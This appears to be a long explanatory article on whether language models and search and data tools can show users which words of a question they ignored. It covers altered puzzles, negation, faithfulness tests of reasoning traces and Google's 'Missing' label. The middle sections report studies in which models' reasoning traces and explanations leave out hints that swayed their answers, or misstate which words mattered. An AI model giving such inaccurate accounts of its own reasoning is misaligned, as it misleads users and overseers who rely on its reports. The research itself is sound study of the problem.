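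The researchers examined 800 examples and analysed the questions that the system had answered correctly. Of the shortened questions, 32% were reduced to a single word, and only 10% still needed seven or more. Stricter scoring would probably give less extreme figures, because an answer counted as right if it contained at least one word of the correct answer. The system also answered some questions correctly only after the researchers removed words.

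Much of this comes from the passages, which were short and stuck to one topic. If a passage about the Grand Canyon mentions only one "type" of anything, a reader could also guess the question from the word "type" alone. The other nine words were redundant for that passage, though they would matter in a search across many texts. A display based on this test would grey out nine of the question's ten words above a correct answer.

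The photograph system would have had the same problem, and its figures allow a rough estimate of how bad it could be. Suppose a display marks the subject of a question whenever replacing it leaves the answer unchanged. Of every 100 answers, about 61 are right, and the mark would appear on about 46 of these. Nobody reported how often it would appear on the 39 wrong ones. Even if it appeared on all of them, a marked answer would have a 46% chance of being wrong, compared with 39% for an answer picked at random. The unmarked answers would all be right, but there would be only 15 of them. If the mark appeared on about three-quarters of the wrong answers, as it does on the right ones, it would not help users tell them apart.

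### Conditions that reasoning models override

Current language models rarely fail in such a simple way. Many are reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in a long intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether these models respect a condition that turns a familiar problem into a different one in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*. They wrote 84 mathematics problems with an added condition and 80 altered versions of well-known puzzles.

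One puzzle resembles Fibonacci's problem about breeding rabbits, except that the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so the population never changes. A reasoning model changed the phrase to "temporarily infertile" and worked out the usual Fibonacci sequence. Another puzzle included a statement that it was not the Tower of Hanoi, a famous puzzle about moving discs between pegs. A model treated the statement as a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

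These models had registered the condition. The researchers checked this by having another language model read the first 15 paragraphs of each trace and judge whether they reflected the conditions in the question. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba that can run with or without a trace, registered the conditions in 96% of its runs on the altered puzzles when it wrote a trace, but answered only 38% of those runs correctly. Without a trace, it registered the conditions in 84% of runs and answered 74% of those correctly.

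Not every model behaved like this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's overall accuracy on the altered puzzles fell from 73% to 53% when it reasoned at length, but Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 66% either way, and one Qwen reasoning model did better than the model it was built on. The puzzles covered only ten basic ideas, and when the judge finds a condition in the text, that doesn't establish how much the model relied on it. Still, a drop from 96% to 38% is too large to be explained by an imperfect judge.

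The researchers also compared each paragraph of a reasoning trace with the solutions to the original and altered problems. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution grew as the reasoning went on. Limiting Qwen3-32B's reasoning to 2,000 tokens raised its accuracy on altered mathematics competition problems from 30% to 51%, but lowered its accuracy on the original problems from 73% to 29%. Stating in the prompt that the question contained no typing errors helped only somewhat.

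Models can also ignore part of an ordinary factual question. *Beyond Facts* (2025) examined answers with this problem and found that models often began by writing that the answer might not fully fit, then gave the wrong answer anyway. They also tended to name famous people or things whether or not these fit the description.

### Familiar puzzles with a few words changed

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) edits 97 well-known puzzles as little as possible to make each one trivial. One puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour, and the task is to work out whether all of them can end up the same colour. They can't, and proving it takes some mathematics. If the 13 is changed to 15, they can, because each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon.

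Every model did worse on the altered puzzles, which were easier, than on the originals. GPT-4o solved 75% of the originals and 20% of the altered versions. OpenAI's later reasoning model, o3, solved 88% and 74%. The models could handle the logic, since every model tested on a subset of 64 puzzles did better when the researchers kept the easy problem but changed the setting, for example from chameleons to football fans.

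Four people also read the solutions and noted which ones contained steps or assumptions wrongly recalled from the original puzzle. Their counts, combined with the accuracy figures, show how well these errors predicted a wrong answer.

| Model | Wrong answers with recalled material | Right answers with recalled material |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63 of 78 (81%) | 13 of 19 (68%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37 of 50 (74%) | 4 of 47 (9%) |
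| o1 | 32 of 39 (82%) | 6 of 58 (10%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 of 36 (83%) | 4 of 61 (7%) |

Recalled material in a solution was a weak sign of a wrong answer for GPT-4o, but a very good one for the other three models. For example, o1's solutions were wrong 84% of the time when they contained recalled material and 12% of the time when they did not. This is far better than anything the photograph system could have offered, mostly because of the questions used. Malek and colleagues chose each edit so that it changed the correct answer, whereas most words in an ordinary question do not affect the answer.

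A model can recall material from a familiar puzzle without ignoring the words that were changed. On the altered chameleon puzzle, o1 worked through the original puzzle's proof with the new number and found that the proof no longer ruled the outcome out. This led it to the right answer, so the changed number did affect its response. The people who spotted recalled material also had the original puzzle for comparison, which a user may not have.

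In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on newer models and on people. They changed a few words in each of 30 riddles so that the literal answer became correct. In one original, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and each gets one, because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. In the altered version they catch four fish, so there are four people. Nine models answered each riddle ten times without an extended reasoning mode, and 100 people answered six riddles each.

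The table gives accuracy on the original and altered versions for some models from each study. The studies used different puzzles, so only rows from the same study are comparable.

| Study | Who answered | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malek and colleagues | GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% |
| | o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% |
| | o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% |
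| Fascendini and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 93.5% | 46.6% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 91.1% | 43.5% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.8% | 48.3% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 91.1% |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 61.6% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 30.1% |
| | People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Newer models clearly did better in the 2025 study, but the 2026 results are mixed. Google's model improved from 48% to 91% between versions, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same, with a difference well within the margin of error. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the original riddles but the worst on the altered ones, below the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

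Memorization explains part of this. When Fascendini and colleagues gave the models the first 40% of each original riddle, some could recite much of the rest, and the better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to get the altered version wrong. But a model that has memorized the originals can still answer the altered versions correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each recited 43% of the riddles almost word for word, and only one of them failed on most of the altered ones.

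Treating a small change to a famous riddle as a slip may usually be right, because almost everyone who types something very close to the riddle wants the famous answer. But a user who did mean "four" gets a wrong answer with no hint that the model treated the word as a slip. A mark on "four" could help in such cases.

Models also ignore words in questions that are not altered versions of existing ones. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) includes a Swahili riddle that asks for the "home of the Lunatic Express", a nickname for the Uganda Railway. Several models overlooked "home" and answered with the railway itself. The correct answer was the Railway Museum in Nairobi. More reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on these riddles by 6.3 percentage points, but web search lowered GPT-5.5's by 11.8 points, perhaps because searching made it rely more on the familiar phrase.

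### Long lists of instructions

A prompt to a current model may contain dozens of instructions, and the model can overlook any of them. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Jaroslawicz and colleagues gave 20 models between 10 and 500 rules at once, each requiring the output to include a certain keyword. The strongest models' performance stayed steady up to a point, then declined more sharply as the list grew. Newer models seem to be better at following instructions. In *The Instruction Gap* (2026), GPT-5 (Medium) had the fewest violations, at 660, while other models had as many as 1,330.

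An ignored instruction is much stronger evidence of a fault than an ignored word in a question. If the user asked for a keyword and the output lacks it, the output is wrong in that respect. A program can also check for the keyword without using attribution scores. Instructions such as "be tactful" are harder to check, so a user would again depend on some judgement about whether the model had followed them.

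### Negation

"Not" is probably the word users would most want a display to get right. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions from six existing test sets. They looked only at cases where the model had answered the original question correctly. If a model correctly answers that Madrid is the capital of Spain and is then asked what is not the capital of Spain, any other city is a correct answer.

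Models often repeated their original answer when "not" was added to the question. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in about 40% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%. Among the open models, the rate ranged from 37% for Gemma 3 27B to 71% for Llama 3.1 8B. Size helped within the Gemma family, where the largest of the three models tested was the 27B and the smallest repeated its answer in 61% of cases. The two commercial models did no better than the best open one, despite being much newer. Models were more likely to repeat an answer if they had been confident of it when the question had no "not".

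People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, and someone who heard the question might well assume a slip of the tongue. These rates are therefore weak evidence of how often the same models overlook "not" in a sensible request. But models have also had trouble with negation in tests that use more natural tasks. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy differed dramatically depending on whether the same negation appeared as a prefix, as in "unlikely", or as "not". It also cites Elkins and Chun's 2026 audit of ethical decisions, in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation.

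The problem does not reliably shrink with each release. On questions about negation and exceptions in *BrainBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 with extended thinking scored lowest, at 47%, and the older, smaller GPT-4o Mini scored highest, at 73%. One category in one benchmark cannot show that newer models are worse at this, but it is a reason not to assume they are better.

In the test by Yoon and colleagues, an unchanged answer is almost always wrong, because the same answer cannot be correct both with and without "not". A deletion test would mark "not" as ignored, and the user would be right to reject the answer. The mark works here because the ignored word determines the correct answer, which is also why recalled material worked as a sign on the altered puzzles.

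An attribution score might not give the same warning. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, had six families of open models complete 648 short statements, such as "An animal that cannot fly is a". The models preferred the correct ending in 92% to 97% of cases without negation, but in only 45% to 58% of cases with it. Adding the negation shifted the odds towards the correct ending in at least 95% of cases for every model, but often by too little to change which ending came first.

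The researchers traced much of the failure to the networks' later layers, where some components promoted words associated with the negated idea, such as "bird" after "cannot fly". Switching off attention in those layers, which stopped them from bringing in information from earlier words, raised accuracy on negated statements to 64–69%. Yoon and colleagues found similar competition between answers in their models. Negation weakened the original answer and strengthened an alternative, but the model still gave the original answer when the weakening was not enough.

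If "cannot" makes "bird" less likely but "bird" is still the top prediction, a method that scores words by their effect on probability could well give "cannot" a sizeable negative score. The display would then show "cannot" in strong blue, and a user might think the model had understood it. Similarly, a reasoning model could write a paragraph about "permanently infertile" and then solve the old puzzle, in which case the phrase would have affected the trace without determining the answer.

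A deletion test on the final answer could catch both failures, because the answer would stay the same without the word. But because answers vary between runs, a reasoning model would probably have to write several new traces for each deleted word. Jang and colleagues ran each question 16 times in their main experiments. At that rate, testing every word of a 12-word question would take 208 runs, including 16 for the original question.

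## Whether a language model can report what it ignored

Users can read what a model writes about its own reasoning without the extra runs that a deletion test needs. Chat systems already show such text, for example in a panel headed "Thinking", but they don't show attribution scores. A user who wants to know whether the system overlooked "not" will read that panel or ask the system.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of text that a user might read. A raw reasoning trace is the text that the model generated before its answer. A reasoning summary is a shorter account of that trace. A post-hoc explanation comes after the answer and argues for it. People often read a trace as a record of how the model reached its answer, and there is some reason to, because the model generates the answer partly from the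 trace. There is less reason to read a summary or a post-hoc explanation that way, because either could be completely different without changing the answer.

### What current products show

Users of the main commercial systems see at most a summary of the model's reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, no setting returns the raw trace, only a summary written by a different model. On newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, developers receive the summary only if they ask for it, so an app built on Claude may not show its users even that. Anthropic's own Claude app includes a summary in a "Thinking" section that users can open. Several of the newer models may refuse if asked to write out their reasoning in the answer.

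OpenAI similarly withholds the raw trace and provides a summary only to developers who opt in, according to its *Reasoning models*. Vercel, a hosting company, documents the same option for GPT-6 Astra. Google lets developers request "thought summaries", which are shortened versions of the model's raw thoughts, but warns in *Gemini thinking* that a summary may be empty. Raw traces are still available from some models that people can run themselves. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks services that host its open model to return the raw trace unless a request excludes it, but says its own hosted models won't do so for now.

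According to Amazon Web Services' *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while Claude 4 models return a summary. The best-known test of reasoning traces used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it examined a kind of text that users of later Claude models do not see. If the word "not" is missing from a summary, the model may have ignored it, the model may have used it without mentioning it in the trace, or the summariser may have left it out.

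### Influences that a trace leaves out

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output. Researchers usually test it by adding something to a question that changes the model's answer, then checking whether the model's explanation mentions the addition.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features systematically influenced the models' answers, but the models' step-by-step explanations did not mention them.

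Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning traces mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a long, careful-looking trace is not a sign that the model has reported what influenced its answer.

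Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces left out about three-quarters of the hints that swayed its answers, so a user who assumed that the model had ignored anything missing from its trace would have been wrong about those hints. The figure does not show how often an unmentioned hint had swayed the answer, because that also depends on how many hints had no effect.

Young tested the same kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, whose learned weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds, for a total of 41,832 runs. In the 10,276 cases where a hint influenced the answer, the rate at which models acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. When the hint was an answer suggested by the user, the average was 53.9%. How a company trained its model predicted the rate better than the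 model's size did.

These percentages depend heavily on who or what does the grading. Young had earlier compared three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases, and the rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints in which the user suggested an answer, some of the classifiers agreed with each other only slightly more often than they would by chance. The gap between 39.7% and 89.9% is too wide for grading alone to explain, but grading could account for small differences between models.

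Young also searched for words related to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. He infers that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in the answer. A simpler explanation may be that answers are usually much shorter than traces and leave most things out. In either case, someone who reads only the answer will miss most of the influences that appear in the trace.

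A planted hint also differs from a word such as "symmetrical" because it gives away an answer that the model is supposed to work out, while "symmetrical" is part of the question that the model reasons about. Traces probably mention ordinary question words far more often than hints. If so, these tests understate how well traces list the words that a model used. With ordinary question words, the more likely mistake is that a trace discusses at length a word that has no effect on the answer.

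In its 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic stated that it did "not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness" (quoted in Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*). Its current guide is more positive, stating that Claude draws on its thinking to produce the final answer and that summaries preserve the key ideas. These statements describe how the feature is meant to work, and a user could not tell from them how often a summary omits something that mattered.

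### "Let me check the image again"

A model can write about a step without usefully carrying it out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes research that measured models' internal activity and showed that they can settle on an answer early and keep generating reasoning anyway. A paragraph about the word "not" written after that point would make it look as if the model had considered the word, even though the answer was already fixed.

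Vision-language models, which take both images and text, often write something like "let me check the figure again" while reasoning, and many users would find this reassuring. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models really look again. They let a model reason about one image, added a phrase of this kind to its text, replaced the image with a similar one that had a different correct answer, and let the model continue. If it really looked again, it should have noticed that its earlier text no longer matched the image.

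They made 800 pairs of images for questions that mostly involved mathematics, diagrams or specialist knowledge, and tested 15 models. They also ran a version with the same swap in which the user sent a new message asking the model to check the image. The table gives accuracy for the four models they studied most closely. "Thinking" models are trained to reason at length, and "Instruct" models are their ordinary counterparts.

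| Model | New image from the start | Swapped when the model's text announces a check | Swapped when the user asks for a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 69.1% | 46.6% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 76.0% | 36.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 81.1% | 61.3% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 88.8% | 34.1% | 85.4% |

The largest Thinking model answered 88.8% of questions correctly when it was given the new image from the start, but only 34.1% when the image changed as it wrote that it would check. Its accuracy recovered almost completely when the user asked it to check, so it could read the new image and correct itself even with all its earlier reasoning in place. The ordinary version of the same model lost much less accuracy. Training a model to reason at length seems to have made it more likely to stick to what it had already written.

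Shi and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' attention to the image. In one layer of the largest Thinking model, attention rose by only 1.07 points after the announced check, compared with 2.21 points after the user's request. When the researchers doubled the 8B Thinking model's attention to the image, its accuracy after the swap rose from 36.6% to 54.8%. This is good evidence that weak attention to the image caused part of the failure.

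Models write such phrases themselves in 87% to 97% of their responses. When the researchers swapped the image at one of those points, instead of inserting the phrase themselves, the results were similar or worse. The largest Thinking model's accuracy was 35.3%.

A more serious objection is that images do not change halfway through a real conversation, so a model that read the image correctly the first time loses nothing by failing to look again. But a check is meant to catch a wrong first reading, and swapping the image reproduces that situation because the model's text then describes something the image does not show. The test requires access that commercial services do not provide, so all 15 models had open weights, and the leading commercial models may do better.

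*Mirage* (Asadi et al., 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which models produce detailed descriptions and reasoning traces for images that nobody supplied. Those traces may mention the image often, but it cannot have contributed to them.

Whether a trace mentions a word therefore does not prove whether the model used it. If the trace mentions "not" but the model ignored it in its answer, the user gets no warning and may accept a wrong answer. The user may also reject a right answer because the trace never mentions a "not" that the model handled correctly.

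### Asking the model to explain itself

The user can also ask the model which parts of the question affected its answer. Mayne and colleagues make the best case for taking the reply seriously. They argue that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do with similar inputs.

They gave a model a case, such as a patient's profile, and collected its answer and its explanation. A second model then predicted how the first would answer another case that differed in one or two features. It made the prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers used 18 models, 7,000 pairs of cases and five different predictors, and measured the benefit as

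NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

where A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it. NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain, and it is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanation has delivered 9 of a possible 30 points, and the NSG is 30%.

Explanations from every model helped, with an NSG of 11% to 36.5% and accuracy gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues also tried explanations written by other models that had given the same answer. These helped less, even when the other model was stronger, which suggests that a model has some information about its own behaviour that other models lack. The gains were similar when the predictors saw reasoning traces instead of explanations.

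The predictors were language models, and the cases were short profiles with yes-or-no answers, so a person reading an explanation of a long answer might benefit more or less than the predictors did. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong prediction.

In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight, and explained that the numbers were equal and that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. This implied that the words "men" and "women" made no difference, but when the researchers swapped them, the model chose to swerve and kill the men. A display based on its explanation would have shown both words in grey, even though they determined the answer.

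A product could check such reports before showing them. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes three kinds of report that a researcher can test. The model can list the words that contributed to its answer, remove words from the input, or edit the input so that its answer should change. The researcher then gives the altered text back to the model and checks whether the answer changes.

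*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at writing edits that changed their own answers, with the success rate rising 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. That trend may not extend to the largest systems, since Mayne and colleagues found that explanations improved steadily with size in one family of open models but showed no clear pattern among commercial ones.

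This approach takes little compute, because the model proposes a single edit and one run tests it. But the proposed display needs to show which words the model ignored, and a successful edit only identifies words that matter. It does not show whether the model ignored the words that were left unchanged.

### Predicting the effect of something missing

Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, came closer to asking a model which parts of its input it did not need. They withheld part of the input from ten vision-language models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In a film task, for example, they gave a model the plot summary without the poster and asked it to list the film's genres, predict its answer with the poster as well, and state whether the summary alone was sufficient. They then supplied both and compared the model's new answer with its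 prediction.

Two other tasks presented a mathematical problem as both text and a picture. One was about whether a function is odd or even, and the other was about the maximum flow through a network. The fourth task used questions about driving, with six camera views split into two sets of three. The table gives each task's median across the ten models and both ways of withholding part of the input.

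| Task | Answers the model expected to change | Answers that changed | Share of changed answers where the model had called its input insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6% | 70.1% | 13.9% |
| Odd or even functions | 0% | 7.4% | 0% |
| Maximum flow | 0% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Driving questions | 1.8% | 28.7% | 58.6% |

In 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and withheld input, the models underestimated how much the withheld input would change their answers. In the other two, the answers didn't change. The models called their input insufficient too rarely, but when they did, they were usually right on the film and driving tasks. On the film task, the missing part changed the answer in a median of 77.6% of those cases.

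The film figure is the weakest, though it looks the most dramatic. An answer counted as changed if a single genre differed, and the open-weight models' genre lists were already unstable. Asking for the prediction in the same prompt as the answer changed about 60% of their lists, even though the poster or summary stayed the same. When the plain prompt was used both times, supplying the missing part changed about 61%. Javadov and colleagues concede that they can't separate the effect of the new information from a general sensitivity to any change in the input.

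The wording of the prompt also affected the models' predictions. It told them to repeat their answer if the missing part would add nothing. When the researchers removed that sentence for two of the larger open models, the median share of films on which the models expected a change rose from 10.3% to 32.0%, still below the actual share of 68.8%. Most of the runs had extended reasoning switched off, but switching it on for two small models made almost no difference to the overall gap.

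The maximum-flow result is harder to dismiss. The text and the picture contained the same information, so the models correctly reported that the second version should add nothing. But contrary to their reports, it did change their answers, because they handled text much better than pictures. The reports seem to describe what should matter to the problem rather than what affected the models.

The driving task supports the same conclusion. Annotators had marked which camera view contained the evidence for each answer. After seing all six views, the models stated which set of views they would have needed. When this statement picked out a single set, it matched the annotation 97.3% of the time. When the researchers ran each set alone and looked for the one that reproduced the answer, that set matched 86.9% of the time. A model may therefore be quite good at judging which words in a question are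 important, even if it is bad at reporting which ones it used. The display needs both kinds of information, which suggests asking a model which words are important and using a test such as deletion to find which ones the system used.

### Seeing that the model misread the question

A reasoning trace can be useful to a user even if it doesn't faithfully record everything that influenced the answer. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude restates the question when thinking. If the restated question differs from the one the user typed, the user can see the mistake without knowing how the model works or what the right answer is.

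The reasoning model that changed "permanently infertile" rabbits to "temporarily infertile" ones made this kind of mistake visibly in its trace, as did the model that dismissed part of a puzzle as a typing error. Anyone who had written those puzzles and read the traces would have known to reject the answers. Young cites a related argument by Baker and colleagues that reasoning traces can be highly informative for monitoring a model even when they are not fully faithful.

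A restatement also lets users compare two meanings instead of working out whether each grey word matters. Grey words look the same whether the system ignored "please" or "not". Suppose someone writes "Please list hotels that do not allow dogs". If the trace begins "the user wants a list of hotels that do not allow dogs", the user can easily see that the missing "please" is harmless. If it begins "the user wants a list of hotels that allow dogs", the mistake is just as easy to see.

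A misreading of the puzzle in a model's trace is a reason for users to reject the answer. A correct restatement is much weaker evidence that the answer is right, and isn't enough reason to accept it. Qwen3-32B usually noted the altered conditions in its traces but still got most of those puzzles wrong.

Most users would also have to rely on a summary. OpenAI's guide includes one for the question "What is the capital of France?", and it begins by restating the question. If a user typed "What is not the capital of France?" and the model answered "Paris", a similar summary would show that the model had missed the "not", but only if the summariser reproduced the misreading. If the summariser corrected the restatement to match what the user had typed, it would remove the only sign of the misreading.

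## Search and data tools that already mark dropped words

Search engines and data tools marked dropped words for ordinary users years before chat systems began showing summaries of their reasoning. These tools are the closest thing in everyday use to the 2018 proposal, though it is much easier to check whether a search result lacks a word than whether a neural network ignored one.

### Google's "Missing" label

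Around 2011, Google began routinely returning pages that lacked some of the words in a search. Searchers could no longer require a word by putting a plus sign before it, and quotation marks did not always work either. *Google offers to include missing search terms*, a blog post by someone who runs search workshops, reproduces the explanation Google's Dan Russell gave at the time: people often type five to ten words that no page contains together, so Google drops the least common ones so that they see some results. Russell added that "99% of searchers have no idea why they'd want to hard AND", meaning to require every word.

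The 99% figure comes from a blog comment and looks like a guess, but the policy makes sense for most people because an empty page of results is little use. However, the least common word in a search is often the most specific. Someone who types "broad beans eleonora" wants one variety of bean, and "eleonora" is probably the first word that Google would drop. This rule would rarely drop common words like "please". A mark on a dropped search term is therefore more likely to matter than a mark on a typical ignored word in a chatbot question.

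Some searchers complained, and within weeks Google added a setting called Verbatim, which runs a search exactly as typed. People who didn't use it still had to open a page to find out which of their search words were missing from it. Search Engine Roundtable, a news site about search engines, first covered struck-out search terms in 2012, and by the end of 2013 some people were seeing missing words struck through under individual results. The format that lasted was the word "Missing:" followed by the absent terms. One webmaster thought Google's attitude was that users didn't really know what they were searching for.

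In June 2018 Google added a link beside the label, as reported in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Snippet Shows "Must Include" When Query Doesn't Match* (2018). The link read "Must include", followed by the missing word. According to Android Police, users could click it to repeat the search with quotation marks around that word.

It is unclear whether Google still shows the label. Its current help page on how results relate to a search does not mention it. According to the page, results may contain only some of the search terms, and a panel called "About this result" can list the ones that do appear. To find a missing word this way, a user has to open a result's panel and work out which of their words is not listed. Google's *Here's an update on our efforts to simplify the search results page* (2025) announced that the company was phasing out features that few people used, so the label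 may have been removed or become rarer.

### What the label means

When Google marks a search result "Missing: eleonora", it means that the page doesn't contain the word "eleonora", which anyone can check by opening the page and searching for it. Google may still have used the word to rank other pages higher, so the label doesn't mean that Google ignored it.

Google can even choose a page because of a word that the page doesn't contain. According to Google's help page, a search for "the google blog" can bring up a site called the Keyword because other sites use those words when they link to it. A deletion test on that search might well show that the words mattered, even if the page never used them.

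The blog post on missing terms describes a search that shows both the value and the limits of the label. Its author wanted Eleonora broad beans from the seed supplier Tamar Organics and typed "broad beans eleonora tamar organics". The first two results were exactly right. The next two had a label showing that "eleonora" was missing, which would have helped a user choose between results.

Then the author clicked "Must include: eleonora". This should have narrowed the list, but the number of results rose from 8 to 20,700. The fourth page on the new list lacked both "tamar" and "organics" but had no label marking them as missing, so a page without a label did not necessarily contain every word. Searching for "broad beans", "tamar organics" and "eleonora", each in quotation marks, cut the list to three results but removed the supplier's own pages, which had "broad bean" and "beans (broad)" instead.

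This was one person's trial of one search, and when 20 people tried it in a workshop, they got 11 different versions of the results. Still, it shows that a missing word can be harmless and that requiring it can exclude the best answer. Google makes the same point with a search for "jogging shoes", where a good page may say "running" instead of "jogging".

Search Engine Roundtable, which follows search closely, has described the label in two different ways. It once explained that the missing words were not in the snippet, the short extract shown under a result, but its 2018 article described them as missing from the results. The difference matters because a page can contain a word that its snippet leaves out.

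Lexis+, a legal research service, uses the same two labels and defines them more clearly. LexisNexis' *Knowledge & Research Consultant Research Tip* (2021) explains that "Missing" and "Must include" appear below a document in the results when it lacks some of the search terms. If there is no label, the document contains them all. A lawyer can use the absence of a label as well as its presence, provided the software applies the rule consistently.

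This method does not work for systems that write an answer. A search result should usually contain the user's words or similar ones, but an answer can respond to a word without repeating it. For example, the absence of "symmetrical" from the photograph system's answer, "very", does not show whether the system used the word.

### Data tools that show how they read a question

Tools that answer questions about spreadsheets and databases come closer to the proposal, because the user sees an answer or a chart instead of a list of pages. *Analyza* (Dhamdhere, McCurley and colleagues, 2017) describes a system of this kind at Google. Two of the researchers, Kedar Dhamdhere and Mukund Sundararajan, were also among the four who made the 2018 proposal.

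Analyza first matches the words in a question to things in the data, using spelling, word stems and synonyms. In "mobile clicks from france", it would recognise "clicks" as a column of numbers, "mobile" as a kind of device and "france" as a country. A grammar then combines these into a structured form with slots for things such as quantities, filters and dates. The system turns this form into a database query or a spreadsheet formula. One slot holds the unused terms, which are the words the system could not match to anything.

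The system therefore has a record of the words it left out. An unused term plays no part in the query that produces the answer, so nobody needs an attribution score or a deletion test to identify it. The record cannot show whether the system understood the remaining words correctly. For example, Analyza needs separate information about whether "best" means the highest or lowest value of a particular quantity, and a user could get the wrong list even if the system used every word.

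Analyza repeats the user's question with the unused words struck through, then restates the question as the system understood it. In one example, a user asked for movies in France, and Analyza struck out that part of the question because the data had no information about the country. The restatement also shows any details the system filled in, such as a date range. The system can interpret a question in about a tenth of a second, so users can notice a mistake and rephrase before the answer arrives.

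Dhamdhere and colleagues think a restatement alone is not enough when the system has dropped something. They draw on research into second-language learning, which found that when a teacher repeats a student's sentence in corrected form, the student may hear it as a mere rephrasing. Similarly, a user might read "top movies by revenue" and not notice that "in France" is missing. This is a good argument for showing both the restatement and the dropped words, particularly when questions are long. However, it rests on an analogy with language classes, and they did not compare the two displays in a user study.

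Analyza also handles harmless omissions by not striking through relatively unimportant words, such as conjunctions. Designers can do this more safely for a sales database than for a general chatbot, because they know roughly what people will ask the database.

Two large commercial products used similar marks. Tableau's *Automatically Build Views with Ask Data* describes a feature that drew charts in response to typed questions. It greyed out the words it did not use, and users could hover over the others to see how it had applied them. Microsoft's guide to Power BI's Q&A feature describes a more elaborate scheme: a single underline means that Q&A recognises a word, a double underline that it is trying to, and a dotted underline that it does not. The guide also says that unrecognised words are greyed out. Q&A also restates the question. It makes a best guess even when it doesn't recognise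 a word, so a marked question can still produce a confident-looking chart.

Tableau retired Ask Data from its cloud service in February 2024, and Tableau (2024) presented a newer product, Tableau Pulse, as its replacement. Microsoft plans to remove Q&A in December 2026 and recommends its Copilot assistant instead. Both companies point to more advanced ways of asking questions in ordinary language, so the retirements are not evidence that the marks failed. But the marks depended on a system that assigned each word a role or left it unused. A language model that turns a question into a database query does not necessarily keep such a record. Without one, users who can read the query could still inspect it, but a display of ignored words would have to rely on the less certain methods described earlier.

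### What use of these tools can show

Companies can build a display that marks dropped words and offer it to many people. Google ran a version of Analyza for its sales staff for over a year, and more than 2,000 users asked over 70,000 questions. After two rounds of improvements, the average question had 6.3 terms, and 2.7% of all terms went unused. That is about one unused term for every six questions, so marks would have been rare enough to stand out.

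The unused terms helped the developers, who collected the phrases the system had most often failed to match and added the missing vocabulary. This raised the system's precision, roughly the share of questions it interpreted correctly, from 75% to 81% and then 90%.

Unused words also seem to have been more common in bad interpretations. When a question can be read in several ways, Analyza usually picks the reading that leaves fewer words unrecognised. In a sample of 200 questions from the sales system, Dhamdhere and colleagues found six with so many unrecognised terms that the interpretation was questionable. But they did not report how often struck-through words appeared on wrong answers compared with right ones.

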